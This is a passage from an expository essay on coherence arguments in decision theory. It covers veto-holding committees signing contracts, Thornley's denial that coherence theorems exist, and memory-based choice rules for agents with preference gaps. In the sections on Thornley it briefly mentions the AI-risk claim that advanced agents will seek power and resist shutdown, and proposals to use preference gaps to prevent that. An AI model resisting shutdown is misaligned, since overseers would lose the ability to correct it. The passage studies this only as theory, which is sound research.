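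But Alice would then have to accept some trades that harm her. Suppose an outsider offers a mushroom for 0.55 peppers. The market price is 0.58, so the trade raises the representative's utility and the market accepts. After the authority restores the shares, Alice has about 0.52 fewer peppers and 0.82 more mushrooms, which is a small loss given her taste for peppers. If she could veto trades that leave her worse off after redistribution, she would veto this one, and the representative's utility function would no longer describe what the market does.

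## A committee that signs a contract to stop missing gains

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares argues that Alice and Bob would accept the two offers rather than refuse them, since together the offers give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob no worse off. Alice would then give Bob one of the extra peppers, so each would end up with one more than before.

This changed Wentworth's mind. In 2019 he had written that there is nothing inherently wrong with an agent that won't swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. *Why Not Subagents?* opens by quoting that passage and withdrawing it. He and his co-author Lorell argue that a committee whose members hold vetoes has a reason to sign away some of those vetoes, and to keep doing so until it has a utility function.

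### Side trades and promises

Alice's gift to Bob is a side trade, a transfer between members outside the outsider's offer. Wentworth pointed out that Soares's argument needs side trades at prices other than the market price. If Alice sold Bob the pepper at the market price, he would have to give her something of equal value and would gain nothing from agreeing to the deal. Soares replied that the traders would fight to set up a channel for such transfers, because they would profit from it.

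He also thinks they could manage without one. Suppose Alice and Bob cannot pay each other, and both know they will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. If each vetoes any offer that loses them money, they will refuse whichever one comes. If both promise beforehand to accept either offer, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

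When the offer arrives, the person about to lose a dollar could save it by breaking the promise, so most people would want a contract that a court can enforce. Soares expects sufficiently clever traders to keep the promise even without one, because they would follow what he calls logical decision theory. Under theories of this family, an agent follows the way of deciding that leads to the best results, even when a different act would do better by itself.

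Wentworth's other worry was about what the members would agree on. Doubling every number in Alice's utility function doesn't change her preferences, so "do whatever gives the highest total utility" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. Soares agreed, and said the members also need to know what each of them thinks is fair. For simple bargaining games, he suggested a rule that gives each side a utility halfway between its worst deal and its best. Rescaling does not affect that rule.

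### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell work out their argument using the example of a pizza they have to share. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best, so they disagree only about the three toppings in between.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

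In the essay, strangers offer to replace whatever pizza the pair has with a randomly chosen one. A small version shows how a contract helps. David and John start with either mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be any of the three toppings. If both keep their vetoes, they accept only a trade from mushroom to pepperoni, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

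John and David sign a contract before they know which pizza they will start with. John will stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David will stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 13/6 | 10/6 |
| Both sign | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 14/6 | 11/6 |

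Anchovy gains 1/6 probability from mushroom and loses 1/6 to pepperoni, so its probability doesn't change. Overall, 1/6 of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and each committee member gains 1/6 of a unit.

If they start with mushroom, John loses 1/3 of a unit on average by signing the contract, and David gains 2/3. If they start with anchovy, these amounts are swapped. Neither knows where they will start, so each accepts a small loss in one case for a larger gain in the other. Under the contract, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, the same order as the sums in the first table.

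### Why the contract may need a lottery

Now suppose they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time. They then have a 1/4 chance of an opportunity to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but only a 1/12 chance of one to swap mushroom for anchovy. If both gave up their vetoes, the chance of ending with anchovy would fall from 3/4 to 7/12. John would gain 5/12 of a unit and David would lose 1/12, so David would not sign.

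Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They draw lots as soon as they sign. Anchovy's probability now falls by 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and rises by the same amount from mushroom. The chance of mushroom falls from 1/6 to 1/12, the chance of pepperoni rises from 1/12 to 1/6, and John and David each gain 1/12 of a unit.

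Other probabilities would also benefit them both. If David gives up his veto with probability q, he gains 1/6 − q/4 and John gains q/2 − 1/12, so both gain for any q between 1/6 and 2/3. Soares's halfway rule would pick 5/12. The advantage of 1/3 is that we can tell it is an improvement without knowing how strongly either of them feels, because it only shifts probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

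This matters when the argument moves from committees to a single agent with preference gaps, which may have no members and no numbers to add up. The agent's own preferences still give it enough reason to approve a change that replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves anchovy unchanged, but not enough to approve q = 5/12, which also gives up a little anchovy.

Two times out of three, David keeps his veto after the lots are drawn. The pair then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom and won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy. On a menu of five pizzas, a utility function can describe this by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number. But if the menu also had a slightly better pepperoni pizza that David still liked less than anchovy, the pair would have a preference gap again and need another contract.

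### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the plain Oslo offer, Oslo with the bonus, and Lisbon. They claim that such a system can always fill in its missing preferences, perhaps at random, in a way that moves some probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one and changes nothing else. They also claim that a system without strongly incomplete preferences already has a utility function.

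The claim about other systems is the earlier result for finitely many options, because the assumption about third options rules out exactly strong incompleteness. *Why Not Subagents?* reaches it by sorting options into groups, with no preferences between members of the same group, and numbering the groups from worst to best.

For strongly incomplete preferences, the proof generalises the pizza contract. The system adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes C more common, and raising q makes it rarer. Both start at 1. If C is then rarer than under the old preferences, the system lowers q until C returns to its old frequency, as David and John did. If C is more common, it lowers p instead. Since the frequency changes smoothly, some value restores it, and the net effect is a shift from A to B.

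Finally, a system with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change, because it can do better by its own standards if it binds itself to a contract. If the contract leaves strong incompleteness somewhere else, the system has a reason to amend it. Its preferences can be stable only when no strong incompleteness remains, and such preferences have a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell summarize this as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

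One reader doubted that a random contract stops the system from missing gains. In the reader's example, the chance to swap A for C comes up once on average and the chance to swap C for B comes up three times, so the system takes the swap from C to B with probability 1/3. When each chance comes up exactly once, the system usually fails to get from A to B. Wentworth answered that the contract does not have to be the best one. If any contract improves on the old preferences, then the old preferences were not the best the system could do, and a better contract may exist.

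The resulting utility function depends on what the members expected to happen and how they bargained, as well as on their tastes. Economists have long known that if members can use lotteries, any deal that can't be changed to help one without hurting another maximises some fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. When David and John start with mushroom a quarter of the time, the random contract maximises a sum that counts David's utility twice. Mushroom then scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni both score 7, which is why they can leave the choice between those two to a draw. With equal weights, pepperoni would beat anchovy.

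The weighted sum also depends on the members already being expected-utility maximisers. For a single agent with no such members, the proof assigns numbers to pizzas but does not determine how the agent ranks gambles. When a reader asked how the argument fits with doubts about the independence axiom, Wentworth said he had not looked into it much.

### When the members will not sign

David and John have to sign before they know which pizza they will start with. If they already have mushroom and only one offer is still to come, John would give up something for nothing by signing, because they could not swap anchovy for pepperoni afterwards. If they already have anchovy, David has the same reason to refuse. They can still reach a deal through a side trade. Moving from mushroom to anchovy makes David 2 units better off and John 1 unit worse off, so David could get John's consent on the spot by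 giving him anything that both of them value at between 1 and 2 units.

Without side trades, expecting more random offers does not help. Suppose John and David have mushroom and expect a hundred more offers. John knows that they will accept pepperoni whenever it turns up, and until then he would rather have mushroom than anchovy, so trading mushroom for anchovy can only hurt him. Their preferences are strongly incomplete and every topping may be on offer, yet no change to their vetoes benefits them both. The proof fails here because it assumes that C, in this case anchovy, can become rarer. Under the old vetoes, they never end up with anchovy if they start with mushroom, so David has nothing to concede.

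The gap does no damage in this case, because from mushroom onwards the pair behaves as John would if he chose alone, and it misses no sure gain. The pair has no reason to keep the gap or to close it. The same is true if one of the swaps is impossible, an exception acknowledged in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. Another reader raised irreversible choices, such as one in which a member dies. Nobody will ever offer to reverse such a choice, so a chain of swaps that includes it can't later produce a gain for the person who lost out.

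The members must also agree about what is likely to happen. Suppose John is 90% sure that they will start with mushroom, and David is 90% sure that they will start with anchovy. Each thinks he will probably be the one making the sacrifice and expects to lose about 0.23 units by signing. No choice of probabilities for the two vetoes can make the contract attractive to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree can add bets or insurance to the contract, which works in this case if John and David have something to pay with. If David pays John half a unit when they start with mushroom, and John pays David half a unit when they start with anchovy, each gains 1/6 of a unit on average from either start, so it no longer matters who is right.

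Bargaining can also fail. When mushroom is the start a quarter of the time, John wants David to give up his veto with a probability close to 2/3, and David wants it close to 1/6. Either may hold out for better terms until the first offer has passed. One reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If they might not both benefit from a sale, but could, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade exactly when both would benefit. David is similarly tempted to exaggerate how much he loves anchovy. The deal with a probability of 1/3 is less vulnerable to this than most, because it helps both of them however strong their tastes are, as long as they know each other's rankings and agree about the odds.

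A contract also costs something to write and enforce, and David and John each stand to gain only a fraction of a slice. If the lawyer charges more than the contract is worth, refusing to sign is not a dominated strategy. Another reader noted that members might have preferences about the deal-making itself, such as a dislike of settling things by lot. The conclusion that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies therefore assumes that contracts cost less than the gains they secure.

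Wentworth and Lorell themselves point out that the members, oddly, think ahead only some of the time. When an offer arrives, David and John consider only whether they like the new pizza better than the old one, but when they sign the contract, they consider all the offers that may follow. If they always thought ahead, they might want to trade down. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a vegetarian will turn up and give them a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. Holding mushroom is then worth 3.25 to David and 3.5 to John, more than either gets from keeping pepperoni, so a contract that turned mushroom into pepperoni would hurt them both.

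The essay proposes to replace the utility of each pizza with the value of holding it at a given moment, including what the members may later get for it. That value changes over time; for example, mushroom is worth 1 and 2 again once the last vegetarian has gone home. So the members would have to commit to a policy for what to do at each moment and after each piece of news, rather than to a fixed ranking of pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell leave the full version of this argument for others to work out.

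### Who wants the preferences completed?

Wentworth's essay was prompted by a contest entry in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using preference gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agrees that a short-sighted committee with vetoes will miss gains, but he denies that this puts agents with preference gaps under pressure to change. An agent that looks ahead and sees that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can make both swaps without gaining a new preference. An agent that doesn't look ahead will keep its mushroom pizza, but it has no reason to change because it will never learn that it could have had pepperoni.

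Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because an agent also has to know which trades will be available. David and John, offered anchovy for mushroom, don't know whether pepperoni will follow. This fairly describes most real trading, but it also weakens the charge that a refusal wastes anything. If pepperoni follows with probability r, accepting anchovy is worth 1 + 2r to John, and keeping mushroom is worth 2. When r is below a half, John is turning down a bad gamble, and the pair is not passing up a sure gain.

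Thornley's point about the short-sighted agent applies more widely than he may want. As another reader observed, a short-sighted trader with circular preferences is also content with each swap when she makes it and doesn't notice that she is getting poorer. If such traders are rare, it is because something outside them, such as a designer, natural selection or a training process, penalizes the losses. Wentworth and Lorell rely on the same kind of outside influence when they suggest that a designer or an evolutionary process might set the preferences of an agent that later trades without thinking ahead.

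Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could have reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that training might do so whether the designer wants it or not. He says this differs from the traditional conclusion that a capable agent would see for itself that it must act like an expected-utility maximiser. He is right, and the difference matters in practice because a designer with other aims can choose to leave the agent's preferences incomplete.

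He also doubts that the designer always gains. Suppose an agent has no preference between jobs in Oslo and Lisbon, and it faces one of two situations but can't tell which. The designer thinks they are equally likely. In the first, picking Lisbon leads to a later offer of Oslo with a bonus. In the second, picking Oslo leads to a later offer of Lisbon with a bonus. The agent follows a dominated strategy if it picks Oslo in the first situation or Lisbon in the second, and the total chance of this is one half however often it picks Oslo. Giving the agent a fixed preference between the two cities therefore does not lower that chance.

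The arithmetic is correct, but the designer may still gain. Suppose the agent tosses a coin for its first pick and then, out of habit, keeps what it has, so that it ends up with plain Oslo half the time and plain Lisbon half the time. If the designer makes it rank Oslo with the bonus above Lisbon, and Lisbon above plain Oslo, it will get Oslo with the bonus in one situation and plain Lisbon in the other. Oslo now always comes with the bonus, and Lisbon is as likely as before, which is the kind of improvement that Wentworth and Lorell promise. Thornley's doubt is justified if the agent would have accepted the later offers anyway. In that case the new ranking also removes the agent's chance of getting Lisbon with a bonus.

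### Why aren't you rich yet?

For economists, Wentworth and Lorell offer the alternative title "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". In a complete market, traders can insure themselves against anything that might happen. If Alice and Bob could do this and agreed about the odds, they could sign a contract to keep Alice's share of their wealth fixed whatever offers they received. The tax authority imposed this rule on them in the previous section, where Alice would have vetoed some of the resulting trades. She could accept it if she signed before she knew which trades were coming, and if her share was high enough for her to gain on average. The market would then have a lasting utility function over total peppers and mushrooms.

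Most economists say real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell reply by asking why those economists aren't rich yet. If a market's members miss gains because they block one another, somebody could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the proceeds. In a comment on *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth says the contracts would probably look like insurance. Most of the work would be finding out which side trades the members need under which conditions, and then writing down a simple approximation.

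One reader imagined an entrepreneur persuading residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, who block each other's building projects, to each give up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities. Nobody has made a fortune this way because the residents already know which projects are next door to them, so many would be signing after the starting point is known. They also disagree about what will get built, and the last few to sign could each demand most of the gain.

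Wentworth and Lorell say that either their model describes real markets or there is money to be made. A third possibility is that the contracts would cost more than they would bring in. A market in that position would still have preference gaps, but it would not be wasting resources. Wentworth regards market efficiency as only a good approximation, and cites the trading firm Renaissance, which earns far more than its staff and capital could earn elsewhere. He wants to know whether competition has already produced enough of the necessary trades to make markets behave roughly like a utility maximiser, but he does not try to measure this in his essay.

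Many organisations have given up the veto. Shareholders and club members accept decisions that go against them because they expect to do better over the years than they would if anybody could block anything. But giving up vetoes is not enough to produce a utility function. Suppose three partners choose a topping by majority vote. From best to worst, one ranks them mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni; another ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom; and the third ranks them pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy. Two of the three prefer mushroom to anchovy, two prefer anchovy to pepperoni, and two prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The partners would have missed some gains with vetoes, but majority voting gives them circular preferences, so a dealer can charge them to trade in a circle. A contract of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe has to commit the partners to a single ranking.

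The members must also be able to make a contract. Wentworth remarked to Soares that no argument would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side, and Soares agreed. In his later comment, Wentworth accepts that Soares's argument holds for markets of fairly intelligent agents but is unsure how far it extends to weaker ones. A mind that began as a market of weak subagents might become more intelligent without its parts ever learning to bargain. He adds that if his own values are such a market, he is not convinced he would want to improve himself by making the parts better negotiators.

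## An agent with a preference gap that remembers what it turned down

David and John missed gains because they judged each swap of pizzas by itself, so they signed their contract. A single agent with a preference gap can avoid waste and keep the gap by looking ahead to future offers and remembering which options it has turned down. In 2023, Thornley used such an agent to argue that the standard coherence argument rests on theorems that do not exist.

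### Two swaps that nobody has to accept

The woman with the job offers prefers Oslo with a bonus of a hundred euros a year to plain Oslo, and has no preference between Lisbon and either of them. She missed the bonus when she kept whatever she held, but she can also lose it by being too willing to swap. Suppose she holds Oslo with the bonus, and knows that a recruiter will offer her Lisbon for it and then, if she accepts, plain Oslo for Lisbon. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with plain Oslo when she could have kept the bonus by refusing to swap.

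Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Gustafsson calls it the single-souring money pump. A souring of an option is the same option made worse in one respect. She isn't forced into the loss, because she can refuse either swap without going against a preference. If she tosses a fair coin at each offer, she has a 1/2 chance of keeping the bonus, a 1/4 chance of getting Lisbon and a 1/4 chance of getting plain Oslo. Gustafsson considers the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone, because the recruiter may only end up trading Lisbon for Oslo, which he may not have wanted.

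The pump works only on an agent with a preference gap, not on one that is merely indifferent. In Thornley's example of indifference, an agent might swap one pot of ten dollar bills for another just like it, but it would then refuse to swap ten dollars for nine. His example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may still leave the agent without a preference. A large enough sum would give most people a preference, though Thornley notes that a gap can persist however large the sum.

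Gustafsson treats a gap as indifference if even the smallest change would close it, since calling it a gap or a tie would then make no practical difference. He also assumes that if a gap survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other. He needs this symmetry for a stronger pump, which does force a loss if we accept his other principles.

### What the cited theorems prove

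Thornley reconstructs the coherence argument from two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these agents as expected-utility maximisers. Writers on AI risk usually go on to infer that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

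Critics had attacked many parts of this argument, but Thornley thought they had not challenged its claim about theorems, which he denied. He went through the results people had cited and found that each proves something else.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms exactly when the agent maximises expected utility | Has no bearing on dominated strategies |
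| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Has no bearing on dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of the same general type | Has no bearing on dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can find bets that an agent will accept and that lose it money whatever happens, if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability or it revises them wrongly | Constrain beliefs, not preferences |
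| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class | No other policy dominates the agent's policy exactly when that policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

A Dutch book is easy to build. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. She pays 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth €1 if it rains and the other worth €1 if it stays dry. She spends €1.20 and collects €1 whatever the weather. She can avoid this loss by correcting her beliefs and still have no preference between Oslo and Lisbon.

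The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, because it concerns dominated strategies. Its proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's utilities in each possible set of circumstances. If no available policy dominates the agent's, a flat surface through the agent's point separates the available policies from those that would dominate it. The tilt of that surface gives the probabilities for which the agent's policy is best. Thornley points out that the first step fails for an agent with a preference gap, because no single number can represent the utility of Lisbon.

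Thornley traces the mistaken claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving systems. He argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must rank every pair of options. Omohundro also overlooked continuity. He presented his argument about gambles as a simpler version of one by Green, who had assumed all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence.

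Some of the dispute that followed was about the word "theorem". Thornley had contrasted theorems with money-pump arguments, whose conclusions depend on assumptions that may be false. One reader objected that every theorem has the form "suppose this, then that", and gave one about money pumps. Suppose that for any two situations, the agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other, which is negative if it would need compensation. Suppose also that no round trip makes it pay more than it receives. Then if it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it will not move from Z back to X without compensation, because the three moves together would be a money pump.

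Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only losing money on round trips. The woman with the job offers can satisfy it and keep her gap. Suppose she values a bonus at its face value and wants an extra €300 whenever she changes city. Nobody can extract money from her by trading her around a circle, because they would have to pay her €300 for each change of city. But she will not swap plain Oslo for Lisbon, or Lisbon for Oslo with a €100 bonus, unless somebody pays her.

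The reader accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found that sense odd because any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. The reader and Thornley both accept a version restricted to agents with complete and transitive preferences. That restriction matters more than whether the result is called a coherence theorem, because the argument was supposed to show, among other things, that preferences are complete. The earlier proof for finitely many options derives a utility function without assuming completeness, so someone could fairly call it a coherence theorem. But it assumes that the agent moves only to options it prefers, and a capable agent may not behave that way.

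### Never below what it turned down

Thornley's alternative is a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, the woman may keep Oslo with the bonus or swap it for Lisbon. If she swaps, she then refuses plain Oslo, because she likes it less than Oslo with the bonus, which she gave up. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards, since she does not prefer plain Oslo to Lisbon.

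Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent choose the less preferred of two options, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices and reason back from them. Suppose the agent prefers B to C, and turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The policy could make it choose C only by ruling out B as worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C is worse than A too. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

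Longer series of offers work the same way. If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences don't run in a circle, it can reach at least one outcome to which it prefers no other reachable outcome. If it heads for that outcome from the start, it never turns down anything it prefers to that outcome, so it can always continue without breaking the policy or going against a preference.

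The coffee drinker shows why Thornley assumes transitivity. She prefers one lump of sugar to two and two to three, but has a preference gap between one and three. If she turns down one lump and then has to choose between two and three, the policy rules out two because she turned down something better. She therefore has to take three, even though she prefers two.

Another reader found a stranger case with the same preferences. The coffee drinker first chooses between one lump and three. If she takes three, she can pay a penny to swap them for two, and another penny to swap two for one. She foresees that she would make both swaps and end up with one lump and two pence poorer, so she takes one lump at the start, and would pay a penny for it if she had to. Yet without the later offers, she would sometimes take three lumps even when one was free. She would therefore pay to avoid having more choices.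 Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that she never ends up with an outcome she likes less than another she could have had.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned the idea into a formal rule, in answer to Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents with preference gaps follow dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it meets a broad form of the sure-gain condition, under which its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. An opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, because its preferences cannot force it through a money pump that they do not permit.

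The rule builds on Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, who asks what an agent with gaps may choose from a single menu. The obvious answer is anything to which it prefers no other option on the menu. Bradley thinks this permits too much, and gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
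| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as on a par. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and not clearly better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. If she has to pick one of the three for a prize, the obvious rule, which excludes only options to which she prefers another, permits Ann or Carol. But Carol is no better than Bob, whom the teacher ranks below Ann. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first excludes every option to which the agent prefers another. It then excludes every option that ties with an excluded one, and repeats this step until it can exclude no more, which leaves only Ann.

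Strong Maximality permits at least one option on every finite menu exactly when the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, which Bradley takes from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any circle of preferences and ties that includes at least one strict preference. It is weaker than transitivity, and the coffee drinker with a gap satisfies it. For an agent with transitive preferences, including ties, Strong Maximality and the obvious rule permit the same options.

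Petersen adds memory through a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans still open to it that pass Strong Maximality. It then picks any of these that was not already dominated by a better plan at an earlier point. After the swap to Lisbon in the single-souring pump, Lisbon and plain Oslo both pass the first test. Plain Oslo fails the second, because Oslo with the bonus was available earlier and was better. The second test only decides between plans that are tied or have a preference gap between them, so it never makes the agent go against a preference.

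Philosophers disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen examines several ways of doing it.

| How a Suzumura-consistent agent chooses | When it knows all the outcomes | When some events are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, judging each choice alone by Strong Maximality | No pump can force it to lose, but it may stumble into a loss | Petersen proves nothing for this case |
| Naively, choosing an acceptable plan at each point without asking whether it will keep to it | It can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others | The same holds for plans, if no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
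| Sophisticatedly, predicting its later choices and reasoning back | It reaches a strongly maximal outcome | It follows only strongly maximal plans among those it can carry out, without that restriction |
| Resolutely, choosing a plan and keeping to it | It reaches what it planned for | The same, by construction |

The naive chooser can reconsider its plan at every point without ending up with a loss. Petersen proves that if a plan is acceptable to the chooser now, the rest of the plan will stay acceptable as the chooser carries it out, and that the chooser will never come to accept a continuation it would have rejected at the start. The restriction on probabilities excludes puzzles such as those in which a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to do later. The sophisticated chooser can handle these puzzles as well.

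Reasoning back from the end is awkward for an agent with gaps, because at some points its preferences do not settle what it will do. Petersen borrows a procedure from Rabinowicz in which the agent treats each choice it might make at such a point as a separate case, then compares the results. Under this procedure, Strong Maximality alone does not guarantee that the agent never misses a sure gain, because an option can be acceptable on a small menu but not on a larger one. For example, plain Oslo and Lisbon are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding Oslo with the bonus makes plain Oslo unacceptable. Adding the test that looks back at earlier options restores the guarantee.

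### Three offers, known in advance

Suppose the woman holds plain Oslo, and the recruiter tells her in advance what he will offer:

1. He offers Lisbon for plain Oslo. If she refuses, he leaves.
2. If she accepts, he offers Oslo with the bonus for Lisbon. If she accepts that too, he leaves.
3. If she refuses the second offer, he offers plain Oslo for Lisbon.

| How she chooses | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | She ends with |
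|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each swap alone and keeps what she has unless she prefers the new offer | Refuses | – | – | Plain Oslo |
| Judges each swap alone and tosses a coin when she has no preference | Either | Either | Either | Plain Oslo 5/8 of the time, Oslo with the bonus 1/4, Lisbon 1/8 |
| Looks ahead and remembers | Accepts | Either | Refuses | Oslo with the bonus, or Lisbon |

If she looks ahead, she sees that accepting the first offer can lead to Oslo with the bonus, and that refusing it leaves her with plain Oslo, which she likes less. So she accepts, although she does not prefer Lisbon to plain Oslo. If she then turns down Oslo with the bonus, she remembers it and refuses to go back to plain Oslo, so she never misses a sure gain.

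She still has no utility function, because she still has a preference gap. Lisbon remains acceptable to her even if the recruiter raises the bonus from €100 to €200.

The earlier proof does not apply to her because it assumes an agent that refuses every swap to something it does not prefer. Such an agent can get stuck at any gap of this kind, so the sure-gain condition rules out all of these gaps. An agent that accepts a swap because of what it leads to does not get stuck, so the condition gives no reason to think it has a utility function.

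She does need to know her offers in advance. Her memory would still protect her if the third offer came as a surprise. But if she knew only about the first, she would have no reason to accept it and might keep plain Oslo. Thornley says we should blame such an outcome on her ignorance, not her preferences. He later became less sure that we can assume advanced AI systems will know their offers in advance, which affects how much we can predict about them from his result.

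### A trader who pushes the agent across its gaps

Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing completeness himself: whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump. He did not expect the agent to object. He said that this, together with the money pump against circular preferences and the complete class theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem.

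But an agent with no preference between two options can refuse a swap as well as accept it, and the memory policy specifies when it should refuse. The recruiter can get the woman to trade Oslo with the bonus for Lisbon, but her policy stops her from then trading Lisbon for Oslo without the bonus. The pump would only succeed with that last trade, because it has to leave her with something worse than she could have kept. The pump against cyclic preferences does not work on her either, because an agent can have preference gaps without having cyclic preferences.

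Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of behavior by such an agent, given what it observes, that is incoherent but not dominated. He suspected that Thornley was only pointing to things without preferences, and compared them to a rock, which nobody can dominate because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. The woman with the three offers is a better answer than either of them gave. Her choices steer her away from plain Oslo whatever the recruiter does, and no utility function describes which outcomes she finds acceptable when the bonus changes. But this only becomes visible over more than one run through the offers, and Yudkowsky might reasonably have wanted an example that is visible in a single run.

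### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump than the single-souring one. Suppose the woman holds Oslo with a €200 bonus, and that bonuses of this size are too small to close her preference gap between the cities. The recruiter makes up to four offers, and the dealing ends if she accepts one.

| Offer | If she refuses, she may end with | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo with €100 | Plain Oslo, or Lisbon with €100 | Accepts |
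| Plain Oslo | Lisbon with €100 | Either |
| Lisbon with €100 | Plain Lisbon, or Oslo with €200 | Accepts |
| Plain Lisbon | Oslo with €200 | Either |

As before, she reasons from the bottom of the table to the top. At the last offer, neither choice goes against her preferences. At the offer before that, refusing could leave her with plain Lisbon, which is worse than Lisbon with €100, and could not get her anything she prefers to Lisbon with €100. Gustafsson argues that she should not run a risk that has no possible benefit, so she would accept. She would accept the first offer for the same reason. She ends with Oslo and €100, although she could have refused every offer and kept €200.

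With the memory policy, the precaution helps her. If she turns down Lisbon with €100, she will not take plain Lisbon afterwards, so refusing the third offer leaves her with Oslo and €200. If she turns down Oslo with €100, she will not take plain Oslo. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to Lisbon with €100 or Oslo with €200. Neither is worse than Oslo with €100, and Oslo with €200 is better, so she refuses the first offer.

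Gustafsson discusses agents that keep to a plan as long as they do not prefer to depart from it. He grants that this would block his pump if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it. By the time the recruiter offers plain Lisbon, the better Lisbon offer has gone, and Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost. He thinks only the options still ahead should matter, and the agent has no preference between those.

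He defends the precaution in a similar way. Suppose that in the single-souring pump she trades Oslo plus the bonus for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for plain Oslo. He argues that something about this is irrational, and that the mistake must be the first trade, because she had no preference between the options that remained at the second. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what she will do later, the first trade is a mistake even if she then keeps Lisbon.

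This implies, oddly, that if she were certain to refuse plain Oslo, she could swap Oslo with the bonus for Lisbon only if the recruiter did not plan to offer plain Oslo later. Gustafsson acknowledges the puzzle but thinks it counts against his argument only if abandoning her habit later would be irrational, which he denies.

Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs is less convincing. People go wrong over sunk costs when a past expense leads them to choose something they now like less, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. An agent that follows the memory policy never does this, because it uses the past only where its present preferences leave the choice open. Gustafsson may be right that rationality does not require the policy, but rationality does not forbid it either, and a machine that follows it will not be money-pumped. To predict that capable machines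 have no preference gaps, we would need a reason to expect them not to follow the policy.

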